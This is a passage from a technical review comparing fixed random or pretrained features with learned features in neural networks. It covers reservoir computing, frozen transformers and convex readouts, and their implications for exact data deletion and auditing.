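The noise leaves a few neurons active on only a handful of positive examples. Suppose a block has four bits, its rule is "bit 1 on, bit 2 off", and one neuron is active only on the examples 1010 and 1001. The step adds 1 to the neuron's weight for every bit value that occurs in either example. The only values that never occur are "bit 1 off" and "bit 2 on", which are the two ways to break the rule. On a new input, the neuron's activity before the ReLU falls by 1 for each violation, so it is 2 lower on 0110, which has two violations, than on 1000, which has none. In larger blocks, such a neuron also counts some irrelevant values that happen to be missing from its examples. The readout combines many of these neurons, with different offsets, to approximate each block's rule, and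 then adds up the results.

Such useful neurons are rare, so the network has to be very wide. To reach an error of at most ε, training takes at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

operations for any input distribution, whereas fixed features need at least 2^(cm) dimensions. As m grows, the number of fixed features grows faster than any power of the training time. The difference appears only for huge inputs. With the unknown constants set to 1 and ε at 1%, the bound on training time falls below the number of fixed features only when m reaches several hundred million. Actual training might take less time than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish a gap at any practical size.

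The algorithm's structure matters more for auditing than these numbers do. One step of feature learning provides the whole advantage, and the rest of training is a convex problem on a fixed backbone. If a developer fitted this second stage by ridge regression instead, they could compute the influence of each of its examples exactly and delete any of them exactly. Deleting an example from the first batch would require repeating the feature-learning step and refitting the readout, which is much less work than replaying a long training run. Barzilai's proof depends on the added noise and leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent achieves a similar gap.

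### Limits of the theorems

Dimension complexity is the smallest number of features that can represent every function in a class without error, so it can exaggerate the disadvantage of fixed features. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of functions on n bits that needs at least 2^(cn^(1/4)) features to represent exactly, for some constant c above zero. Yet a random feature map with on the order of n⁴/ε features can approximate each function in the class with an expected error of at most ε, under any input distribution.

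Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, study classes that gradient descent on small batches can learn under every input distribution. They prove that for any way of drawing a target at random from such a class, there is a distribution of random features that can approximate the target with 99% probability. The number of features needed is at most polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of parameters and the precision of the gradients. The proof uses statistical queries, the noisy averages that Patel's learner uses, so a similar conclusion should hold for most functions in Barzilai's class. Barzilai's gap may therefore come from a minority of hard functions, or from the requirement that fixed features make no errors.

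Karchmer and Malach interpret their theorem mainly as a limit on gradient descent. A network that has to succeed on every possible distribution can't exploit regularities in the inputs, which probably give practical deep learning much of its advantage. For example, gradient descent has great difficulty learning a parity of an unknown set of bits when the inputs are uniform, but the task becomes much easier when each bit is more often on than off.

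For the same reason, the class of all parities on n bits, with any number of bits in the product, doesn't separate learned from fixed features. It has 2ⁿ members, and fixed features need exponentially many dimensions to represent it. But Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe practical networks trained by standard gradient methods also need exponential time to learn it. Gaussian elimination learns it quickly by treating each example as a linear equation, and a specially built network can simulate that procedure, so the open question was restricted to ordinary networks.

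Training all the layers doesn't guarantee that a network learns useful features. Yehudai and Shamir explain that in a sufficiently wide network, a limited number of small gradient steps hardly changes the hidden weights. The network then behaves like a readout on random features and has the same limitations. In practice, networks often do change their features. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Reach* that these changes sustained progress where frozen representations stalled.

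These theorems concern features chosen without knowledge of the task. This is their most important restriction for current systems, because pretraining gives the backbone information about which patterns matter. The parity bound still applies to a pretrained backbone, but only as an average over all 161,700 targets, most of which might never come up. If only 1,000 of those parities occurred in practice and pretraining had revealed which ones, a backbone could supply one feature for each, and a readout could represent each of them exactly.

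## Experiments with random fixed features

Lower bounds for parities and steep neurons describe the hardest targets in a class, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. Several recent experiments measure how well random features do on such tasks. Most use sequence tasks and either a reservoir or a transformer whose inner weights keep their random starting values.

### How a reservoir remembers

The reservoir equation given earlier left out three optional settings. With them, as Kleyko and colleagues write it, the state at step n is

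s(n) = (1 − α) s(n − 1) + α tanh(γA s(n − 1) + βB u(n))

As before, u(n) is the input and A and B are fixed. The leak rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the new one replaces. γ scales the feedback from the old state, and β scales the input.

Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, give a condition that guarantees the echo state property, Jaeger's requirement that the starting state wash out. Start two copies of a reservoir in different states and feed them the same inputs. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most

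(1 − α) + αγ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If this number is below 1, the copies converge. With α = 0.5 and γ‖A‖ = 0.8 it is 0.9, and after 100 steps at most 0.003% of the original distance remains. The trace of an old input fades at least as fast, so tasks that need a long memory need a factor close to 1.

Fading memory also affects deletion. If the training data consist of separate sequences, a developer can delete one by subtracting its states from the sums S and G. In a single long recording, cutting out a passage changes every later state, because the reservoir is in a different state when the later inputs arrive. With a factor of 0.9, that change shrinks below the rounding error of double precision after about 350 steps, so the developer has to recompute only about 350 states after the cut.

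### Forecasting chaotic signals

Reservoirs have done particularly well at forecasting chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but magnify small differences. A standard example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. Its next value depends on its current condition, which a few recent measurements usually determine. A reservoir's state holds many non-linear combinations of recent inputs, while older inputs fade. With enough units, a linear combination of these non-linear terms comes close to the next value. The rule is also smooth over a short step, so random features can approximate it with little computation.

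*Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference* (2025) describes how a reservoir forecasts further ahead by using the readout's output as the next input, which changes the state and produces another output.

*CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) compared reservoirs with six trained architectures on 14 synthetic tasks at two levels of difficulty. On Lorenz forecasting, the best reservoir had a mean squared error of 0.00, to two decimal places, at both levels. The two transformers had errors of 0.04 at the easier level and 0.07 to 0.08 at the harder one. The trained recurrent networks had errors between 0.00 and 0.01, so the advantage over transformers may come from having a recurrent state, whether or not it is trained. Leaving the state untrained helped most in the smallest models. With about 1,000 trained weights, the reservoirs averaged 0.00 at the easier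 level, while the trained recurrent networks averaged 0.04 to 0.06.

*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, also concludes that reservoirs can match or beat trained networks on a range of forecasting tasks. It adds that reservoirs are sensitive to their settings and that long forecasts of strongly chaotic systems remain difficult. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 1.1 time units, so making the initial error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only about 2.5 time units.

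This growth also limits how exact a deletion can be in a forecast. Quan and colleagues found differences of about one part in a billion between readouts that were equal apart from rounding. In a Lorenz forecast, a difference of that size would grow to the size of the signal in about 23 time units. Feeding outputs back also makes the forecast a non-linear function of the readout weights. The formula for W₋ still gives the effect of a deletion on the weights, but an auditor has to rerun a long forecast to see how the deletion changes it.

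Good forecasts can take a lot of tuning. In *Adaptive Reservoir Computing for Multi-Scenario Chaotic System Forecasting*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) scored 74.91 on a public benchmark of twelve Lorenz tasks, a result they call competitive. When training data were scarce, they searched over several random reservoirs. For long forecasts, they selected among candidates by directly optimising the benchmark's measure.

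### Copying, selecting and sorting

Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Empirical Boundaries of Reservoir Computing for Few-Shot Sequence Pattern Tasks*, tested seven reservoir designs on twelve sequence tasks with few training examples. They tried each design with two ways of drawing the input weights. They fitted every readout by the ridge formula, so their results apply directly to the convex design. For comparison, they trained S6, a recurrent state-space model that learns to keep or discard information depending on the current input. They also took the best published results for several other models, including transformers and a hybrid of reservoirs and trained attention.

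The table shows eight of the twelve tasks. The numbers are error rates, except for chaotic forecasting, which uses mean squared error.

| Task | Best reservoir | Its design | S6 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.000 | Several, including linear | 0.515 | 0.541 |
| Completing a pattern of symbols | 0.056 | Linear | 0.328 | 0.166 |
| Bracket matching | 0.040 | Gated | 0.260 | 0.232 |
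| Chaotic forecasting | 0.011 | Standard | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Adding marked numbers | 0.006 | Gated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 0.348 | Gated | 0.430 | 0.328 |
| Selective copying | 0.429 | Gated | 0.348 | 0.426 |
| Sorting | 0.477 | Leaky | 0.358 | 0.473 |

Copying suits a reservoir because each output is the input from a fixed number of steps earlier, and even a reservoir without the tanh can do it. If A moves every value one place along a row of units at each step, the input from five steps ago is always in the same unit, and the readout only has to give that unit a weight of 1. A random matrix mixes the values, but inputs from different times still end up in different directions. A linear readout can separate them if there are at least as many units as numbers to store, although in practice rounding and near-overlaps between directions reduce how many it can recover.

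The tanh can spoil this memory by squashing large values. The standard tanh reservoir had a copying error of 0.400 with ordinary random input weights, but 0.000 with input weights that sent the symbols in perpendicular directions at equal strength. Mallea and colleagues explain that the latter weights keep the units near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. The change didn't use any training data.

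Selective copying is harder because the network must copy only the marked symbols, so what it should output depends on the content. Take two symbols a and b and a mark m, which is 1 if a is marked and 0 if b is. The correct output is

b + m(a − b)

This expression contains the products ma and mb, which no linear combination of a, b and m can produce. The reservoir therefore has to supply such products as features for every place where a mark might appear. A trained network can instead learn to respond to marks.

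The gated reservoir imitates this response with random weights that make each unit's leak rate depend on the current input, so some units react more strongly to marked symbols. Only the ridge readout learns from the data, so the training problem stays convex. On the adding task, the gated reservoir had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.316 for the best reservoir without a gate. But its copying error was at least 0.430, and the tanh reservoir that copied perfectly had an error of 0.726 on adding. Someone therefore has to choose the design to suit the task.

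In bracket matching, the designers also used their knowledge of the symbols to give opening and closing brackets gate weights of opposite sign. Without this restriction, the error rose from 0.040 to at least 0.324, worse than the best trained model. They tuned the ridge penalty, leak rate and gate offset on validation data. Subtracting a deleted example from S and G doesn't undo its effect on such choices.

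Theory can guide some of the choices instead. Kleyko and colleagues predicted how accurately thirty kinds of reservoir would recall earlier symbols in random sequences, and used the theory to optimise memory across all the settings together. Because the sequences are random, no user's record affects the settings. But recalling a symbol after a known delay resembles copying, and doing it well is little evidence that a reservoir would be good at selection.

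The reservoirs' advantage over trained models on copying may also depend on short sequences and scarce data. In the tests by Bendi-Ouis and colleagues, transformers copied perfectly at both difficulty levels, while the best reservoir's error rose from 0.00 to 0.70 with longer sequences, longer delays and more symbols. On the adding task, its error rose from 0.00 to 0.69, while every trained architecture reached 0.00. The harder level also had more training examples, which gives trained models more to learn from. Better input weights might have helped the reservoirs, since the hyperparameter search covered only the leak rate, the input scale and the spectral radius (the size of A's largest eigenvalue). That search already involved thousands of configurations and required too much computation to repeat for reservoirs with 100,000 trained weights.

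### Predicting Shakespeare

Predicting text requires selection as well as memory, because the relevant earlier word can be almost anywhere. In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict the next character of Shakespeare from the previous 32. They used a corpus of 9 million characters and held out one sixth for testing. The models came in five sizes, from about 15,000 to 155,000 trained weights.

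| Model | Reservoir units in largest version | Lowest test loss | Equivalent number of equally likely characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Reservoir with trained attention | 160 | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| Plain reservoir | 2,600 | 2.01 | 7.5 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct character. Guessing evenly among the 59 characters in the corpus would give a loss of 4.08, so the plain reservoir learned a lot, but clearly less than the transformer. The plain reservoir's text also shared the fewest seven- and eight-character sequences with the test text.

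These models match only in their number of trained weights. With 2,600 units, the matrix A alone has 6.8 million fixed weights, more than forty times as many as the whole transformer. The plain reservoir was therefore much larger than the transformer but still predicted less well. Köster and Uchida report that reservoirs train and run much faster, but their timings leave out the reservoir's computation, which they assume optical hardware could do almost instantly. On an ordinary computer, the speed advantage would be smaller or might disappear.

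The plain reservoir's training problem is convex, but Köster and Uchida trained its readout by gradient descent on cross-entropy rather than with the ridge formula. They argue that ridge regression becomes computationally demanding with large reservoirs and data sets. It would be practical at this size, because building S from 7.5 million training characters would take about 5 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in minutes. It is less clear how well a readout trained with squared error would predict text, since its outputs are not probabilities.

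In the attention version, a small trained network uses the reservoir's state at each character to compute new weights for combining the reservoir's units. A final trained layer turns the result into predictions. This closes about four fifths of the gap to the transformer with a far smaller reservoir, but the training problem is no longer convex because the output depends on products of trained weights. *ResFormer* (2025), a reservoir model for classifying long texts, makes a similar trade-off by adding a non-linear step to the readout to capture patterns that a linear one can't.

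### Transformers with random weights

A transformer computes a query for each token and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens. The resulting scores determine how much information the token receives from each of them. This lets the model select information by content, and the mechanism exists even before training.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what a transformer could do with its inner weights left random. They froze the 25 million inner weights of a two-layer transformer and trained only the output layer, which is a readout, and the input embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. With both trained, the network solved all four test tasks perfectly. They also trained the embeddings alone and the output layer alone.

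| Task | Output layer only | Input embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Retrieving a value from a list | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the output layer is the convex design, and on modular addition it does no better than guessing. In the retrieval task, the network sees up to 30 pairs of markers and values and must return the value paired with one marker. Picking a value from the list at random would be right about 13% of the time, so a score of 17.7% shows very little retrieval. Zhong and Andreas also tested a simplified transformer that replaces attention with a running sum of the earlier tokens. It scored 17.7% on retrieval, 26.4% on ten-digit addition and 97.3% on brackets. A trained readout on a random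 transformer therefore did about as well as a model that cannot select which earlier tokens to use.

In the retrieval task, training the token embeddings is more useful than training the output layer because the embeddings control what the random layers receive. The difference isn't due to the number of trained weights, since both have 262,144 weights. Training the embeddings steers the network's activity into a few directions in which the random weights already happen to perform the right computation. This only works for computations that need few directions. When Zhong and Andreas trained a random transformer of width 512 to imitate smaller transformers, the error rose sharply as the smaller model's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32.

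Training the embeddings also makes the problem non-convex, because their effect passes through the frozen non-linear layers. For example, if w is a trained embedding and squaring is the frozen layer, the earlier loss (1 − w²)² has two separate minima.

Random inner weights worked much less well for storing facts and modelling language. With 2 layers of width 128, the random transformer memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained weights reached a loss of 2.64. Fully trained models reached losses as low as 1.35, and one with about 0.7 million weights roughly matched the random transformer. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

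Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained the embeddings and output layer of random transformers on ten-digit addition. Accuracy fell from 100% with 2 layers to 23.5% with 8. They traced the drop to the representations of different tokens, which became more alike as depth increased, making them harder for later layers to distinguish. More careful scaling of the random weights might prevent this.

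Dong and colleagues also froze smaller parts of the transformer to find out which need training. One version kept the query and key weights random and trained everything else. Another replaced the attention scores with a fixed random pattern that combines earlier tokens in the same proportions whatever the text contains.

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text |
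|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Random frozen queries and keys | 97.0% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.2% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

With frozen queries and keys, the model came close to the fully trained transformer on the web text and somewhat less close on Wikipedia. But the frozen weights are only about an eighth of each layer's weights. The embeddings and other trained weights change the inputs to the random queries and keys, so the attention scores can still adapt to the task. Fixed mixing prevents this, and retrieval collapses even though most of the model's weights are trained. The fixed-mixing model still scored 92.6% at judging whether restaurant and shop reviews were positive, against 90.6% for the fully trained transformer. Overall sentiment depends on many words at once, so the model doesn't have to find a particular one.

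Dong and colleagues prove that one layer with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. The theorem allows any number of attention heads, so it is compatible with the lower bounds on how many fixed features a hard target needs. It also assumes trained layers after the attention, so it doesn't apply to a single convex readout.

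### What the better results train

On tasks that require selection by content, the largest improvements came from training weights below or inside the frozen part, or from adding trained non-linear layers above it. All of these changes make training non-convex. Deleting a Shakespeare play from the attention reservoir, for example, would require retraining the network that computes the weights or accepting approximate deletion.

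The gated reservoir is the main exception. It gained a limited form of selection while keeping a ridge readout because its designers supplied part of the solution. This is practical when someone can state the relevant rule, such as that opening and closing brackets are opposites, but language depends on far too many such rules to build in by hand. If random features aren't enough, a language system has to learn its features from data, and the guarantees for the readout will not cover that learning.

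All this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, has a version with 405 billion weights, about 2.6 million times as many as Köster and Uchida trained in their largest models. Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, using models with 303 to 374 million weights and 15 billion tokens of text. They replaced some trained matrices with random ones that all layers share.

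| Version | Total weights | Fixed random weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 374 million | None | 2.995 |
| Some matrices random | 351 million | 2 million | 3.048 |
| More matrices random | 303 million | 4 million | 3.153 |

The loss rose only slightly, but about 99% of the stored weights were still trained by backpropagation through all the layers. The random matrices play a larger part in the computation than their share of the weights suggests, because every layer reuses them. Even so, the experiment shows only that a language model can work with some random components. It doesn't show that training a convex readout alone would be enough.

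Köster and Uchida propose measuring how reservoirs improve with size, but their plain design would soon become difficult to enlarge. With 59 possible characters, 10 million trained weights would require about 170,000 reservoir units. If every unit connected to every other, A would have about 29 billion fixed weights. Sparse connections would reduce that number, but fitting a ridge readout would still require the full matrix S, which would take about 230 gigabytes in double precision.

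## Experiments with pretrained fixed features

A backbone pretrained on a large, general dataset has already learned useful features of ordinary images or text. A developer who freezes it gives up only the chance to adapt those features to a new task. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how closely the task resembles the pretraining data and whether a single linear layer can predict the answer from the features.

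### Learning from a few labelled images

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) trains convex readouts on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Its 11 data sets include pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. Most of the backbones are vision-language models, which map images and text into the same feature space. The features of a class's name can therefore serve as an extra training example.

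A simple model determines how much the name should count. Suppose the images of a class scatter around its true centre with variance σ², and the name's features t miss that centre with variance τ². Given n images with average features x̄, the best estimate of the centre is

(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name therefore has the same weight as κ images. Bensaid and colleagues measured κ at 4 to 8 for vision-language models. With κ = 4, the name has four fifths of the total weight when there is one image and one fifth when there are 16.

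Bensaid and colleagues' readout minimises logistic loss, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards W₀, a classifier built from the class names alone, instead of towards zero. The problem stays convex. If squared error replaces logistic loss, it also has a closed-form solution, W = (S + λI)⁻¹(G + λW₀) in the notation used so far, so a developer can still delete an example by subtracting its contribution to S and G. However, Bensaid and colleagues centre the features on the mean of the training images, and deleting an image would change that mean.

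| Backbone and method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best published result | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| CLIP, convex readout | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| DINOv3, convex readout without class names | 62.0% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core, convex readout | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| Larger PE-Core, convex readout | 87.1% | 91.4% |

CLIP is an older vision-language model, PE-Core is a newer one, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. The first four rows use backbones of about the same size. On CLIP's features, the readout trails the best published methods by about 5 points, but switching to PE-Core more than makes up for this. When Bensaid and colleagues reimplemented several of the earlier methods on features from the larger PE-Core, none clearly beat the readout. A developer with few labels should therefore probably look for a better backbone before trying a more complicated method on the old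 one. The reimplemented methods also leave the backbone frozen, so the comparison doesn't show what full fine-tuning of PE-Core would achieve. Fitting the readout took a tenth of a second on average on a consumer graphics card.

### What a linear layer can read

*DINOv3* (2025) tests readouts on much larger training sets. Its main model has 7 billion weights and learned from images without labels. The table shows the accuracy of linear readouts trained on ImageNet photographs, both on photographs and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. It also shows the scores of separate linear readouts for segmentation, which label every patch of an image. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

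| Frozen backbone | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | Segmentation (ADE20k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 49.5 |
| PE-Core | 89.3% | 92.2% | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 42.7 |

PE-Core has the best accuracy on photographs but the worst segmentation score. Its training matched whole images with captions, which required little information about where each object is. A readout can't recover information that the backbone has discarded, so a good score on one task is a poor predictor of performance on another.

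The best segmentation systems score 63.0 on this data set, 7 points above the linear readout on DINOv3. Freezing the backbone is not the main cause of this gap, since DINOv3's developers matched the best fine-tuned system by training a decoder with 927 million weights on a frozen backbone. The decoder had extra training data and sharper images, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In object detection, a frozen DINOv3 with a 100-million-weight decoder slightly beat every fine-tuned system in the comparison. However, both decoders have many non-linear layers, so training them is not a convex problem and the readout's guarantees are lost.

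### Tasks that reward fine-tuning

Medical images differ a lot from the photographs that most vision models learn from. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3 with fine-tuned models about eighty times smaller. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for the three adult data sets on which the paper also tested low-rank fine-tuning. ViT-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, both started from DINOv3 weights.

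| Data set | Frozen, 7 billion weights | ViT-B, low-rank | ConvNeXt-B, low-rank | ConvNeXt-B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 77.7% | 76.2% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| CheXpert | 78.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.9% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 82.7% |

The frozen model, with only a lightweight classifier trained on its features, scores 3.6 to 4.6 points below full fine-tuning. It beats low-rank fine-tuning of the small transformer, but it needed a far larger backbone to do so.

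Part of the reason may be that many findings on an X-ray are small. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues raised the resolution for the fine-tuned models, performance improved most on small, localised abnormalities and hardly changed on large ones such as an enlarged heart. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that frozen features lose information about small lesions. It fitted regularised logistic regression to those features, and used a fully fine-tuned network to check that the signal was present in the pixels.

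Fixed features from small backbones can do far worse. *AdapterTune* (2026) compared training only the last layer with adding small trainable modules, called adapters, inside a frozen transformer. Adapters did better on all 15 combinations of data set and backbone, by 14.7 points on average. With the same small backbone, the gap was 0.6 points for pet breeds, which resemble the objects in ordinary pretraining photographs, and 50.8 points for house numbers. Adapters sit below non-linear layers, so training them isn't convex.

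*AdapterTune* also found that adapters beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 cases. On CIFAR-100, one fully fine-tuned model scored 80.7%, below the 86.4% that Quan and colleagues got from a ridge readout on DINOv2. But every method in *AdapterTune* used the same optimiser settings, and full fine-tuning might have done better with its own. A frozen readout can look strong because its competitor was badly tuned, while its own result doesn't depend on a learning rate if it is a convex problem solved to its minimum.

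Results on satellite images vary by model as well as by task. *Now We Know?* (2026) compared two models trained on such images, TerraMind and THOR. Unfreezing the backbone added 1 to 8 points for TerraMind, and 22 to 23 points for THOR in one set of tests where it divided the images finely. Both models had trained decoders on top, so the comparison measures the effect of freezing by itself.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which classifies infrastructure in satellite images, compared linear readouts with fine-tuning on less training data. When the training set shrank to 30%, linear readouts on pretrained models kept more of their performance than a supervised baseline, but fine-tuned pretrained models kept even more. A fine-tuned DINOv3, for example, lost only 9% of its score. These results only partly support using readouts when labels are scarce, which people often recommend because fewer trained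 weights leave less room for overfitting.

The difference appears larger for text. On SST-2, a film review task, Tavory and colleagues got 83.7% from a ridge readout. The 2021 paper that introduced LoRA, a low-rank method, reports 94.8% for full fine-tuning of a RoBERTa model with 125 million weights and 95.1% for LoRA. The backbones and test data differ, so freezing may explain only part of the 11-point gap. LoRA trains a product of two small matrices, so its training problem would be non-convex even if the network had no non-linear layers.

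### Fine-tuning and shifted data

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning can be less accurate than a linear readout on data that differ from the training set. They compared the two methods on ten data sets with such a shift, for example between photographs and sketches. Fine-tuning was on average about 2 percentage points more accurate on test data like the training data, but about 7 points less accurate on the shifted data.

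They traced the problem to the start of fine-tuning, when the new last layer is still wrong and its errors change the features. In a small example, a pretrained backbone computes one feature, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, with u₁ = u₂ = 1. The output is v times this feature, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so v should be 1. Every training input is (1, 0).

Training a readout on these inputs gives v = 1, and its predictions are correct everywhere. Suppose the developer instead sets v to 0 and trains all three weights by gradient descent in very small steps. The weights v and u₁ grow together until their product is 1. Throughout training, v² − u₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and u₁ = 1.27. The weight u₂ never changes because x₂ is always 0. The model still fits the training data perfectly, but for the shifted input (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

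Fitting the readout before fine-tuning avoids this. If v starts at 1, the error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues recommended this order. In their experiments, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, so it also beat the plain readout on both.

More recent results suggest that the danger is less general. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models trained on X-rays from one source lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points on X-rays from two others, although they included no frozen model in this test for comparison. However, *Now We Know?* found that on a flood-mapping data set, fine-tuning THOR with coarsely divided images could give worse results than freezing it. Readouts have also become more robust as pretraining has improved. DINOv3 scored 10 points higher than DINOv2 on renditions without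 any change to the readout.

### Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

Neural networks trained on one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. A ridge readout avoids this because it can add each new task to S and G. In the three-example readout, if (1, 1) and (2, 2) form the first task and (3, 6) the second, the weight after both is 23/15, the same as if both tasks had arrived together. Gradient descent on the second task alone, with no penalty, would move the weight to 2. That fits the new example but gives predictions of 2 and 4 for the old ones, instead of the correct 1 and 2.

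New classes are just as easy to add. Each class has its own column in G, and that column is the sum of the features of the examples whose target for that class is 1. Every old example has target 0 for a new class, so the new column starts at zero and the developer can fill it in without the old examples.

Researchers call this analytic continual learning. ACIL, which Zhuang and colleagues published in 2022, trains a backbone on an initial group of classes, freezes it, and then updates a ridge readout as more classes arrive. Quan and colleagues describe a later method, ACU, that also handles deletions when all the data are in one place. The resulting readout is the same as one trained jointly, but any accuracy gap between using frozen features and jointly fine-tuning the whole network remains.

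Adding a layer of random neurons between the backbone and the readout can narrow that gap. Suppose two pretrained features a and b are each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. No linear readout on a and b can compute it. But two ReLU neurons can compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), which add up to |a + b|. Subtracting 1 from that sum gives ab in all four cases. Random neurons rarely have exactly these weights, but with enough of them, a linear combination comes close to the product. The random weights don't depend on the data, so training stays convex and deletion by subtraction stays exact.

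RanPAC, which McDonnell and colleagues published in 2023, applies this to pretrained transformers, typically with 10,000 random neurons. It reduced the final error by up to 62% compared with earlier methods on seven benchmarks. The random neurons account for only part of the reduction, because RanPAC can also fine-tune a small part of the backbone on the first task. The features then depend on the first task's data, and subtracting an example from S and G doesn't remove that dependence. Going from 768 features to 10,000 also enlarges S from about 5 megabytes to 800 in double precision, and solving for the weights takes roughly 2,200 times as many operations.

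### Linearised networks as a middle course

A linearised network trains a correction to every weight of the backbone but keeps the output linear in those corrections. It can therefore represent more functions than a readout can, and its training problem is still convex. For example, if a backbone has a single ReLU neuron, max(0, x₁ + x₂), a readout can only rescale the neuron's output. Linearising the neuron adds the derivatives of that output with respect to the two input weights, which are x₁ and x₂ when the neuron is active. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂, which the readout cannot produce.

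*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* tested this on ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. On tasks such as distinguishing bird species, dog breeds and aircraft, the linearised network was about as accurate as full fine-tuning and clearly better than a readout on the last layer. This required replacing the network's ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through even when a neuron is inactive. With standard ReLUs, the linearised network did only slightly better than the readout, possibly because an inactive ReLU has zero sensitivity to its weights and so contributes nothing to the linearised model.

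The backbone's pretrained features also have to suit the task. Accuracy on aircraft improved when the researchers included 30% of the aircraft images in the pretraining data. But the method treats pretraining data as permanent, so improving the features this way left fewer examples that could later be deleted.

Computing the output takes about twice as long as in the original network, which is manageable. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix in the closed-form solution. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the matrix would have 6 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up 5,000 terabytes in double precision, compared with 34 megabytes for a readout on the network's 2,048 last-layer features. An equivalent formula uses a matrix with one row for each pair of training example and class. With 1,000 images and 10 classes, this matrix takes up only 800 megabytes, so exact solutions are possible for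 small data sets. Larger data sets require iterative solvers, which make deletion approximate.

### Frozen Gemma layers on bit strings

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested whether layers trained on text can help with tasks that involve no text. Bektursun froze six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model. He then trained one component to turn strings of bits into inputs for those layers and another to turn their outputs back into bits. For comparison, he did the same with six frozen layers of random weights. These had the same width and number of attention heads as the Gemma layers, but followed the simpler GPT-2 design and had about 2.1 billion weights rather than 2.9 billion.

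The tasks included copying a string, adding binary numbers, and simulating Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on. The table shows the share of wrong bits (0.5 for guessing) on strings of length 30, at the best checkpoint of each run.

| Task | Frozen Gemma layers | Frozen random layers (two runs) | Small model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
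| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.068 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.195 |
| Rule 90 | 0.252 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.164 |

Pretraining clearly helps, because the random layers barely beat guessing on Rule 90. The difference is even larger on shorter strings. At length 20, the longest in training, Gemma made almost no errors on Rule 90, while the random layers got nearly half the bits wrong. Pretraining on text seems to have produced operations, such as matching and copying tokens, that also work on bits.

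But these models are not convex readouts, because the trained input component sits below the frozen layers and its effect passes through all of them. In the experiments by Zhong and Andreas, training the inputs to a random transformer allowed it to retrieve values from a list, while training the output layer achieved very little. Bektursun's comparison therefore shows that pretrained layers are easier to steer than random ones, but it doesn't measure how well a readout alone would do.

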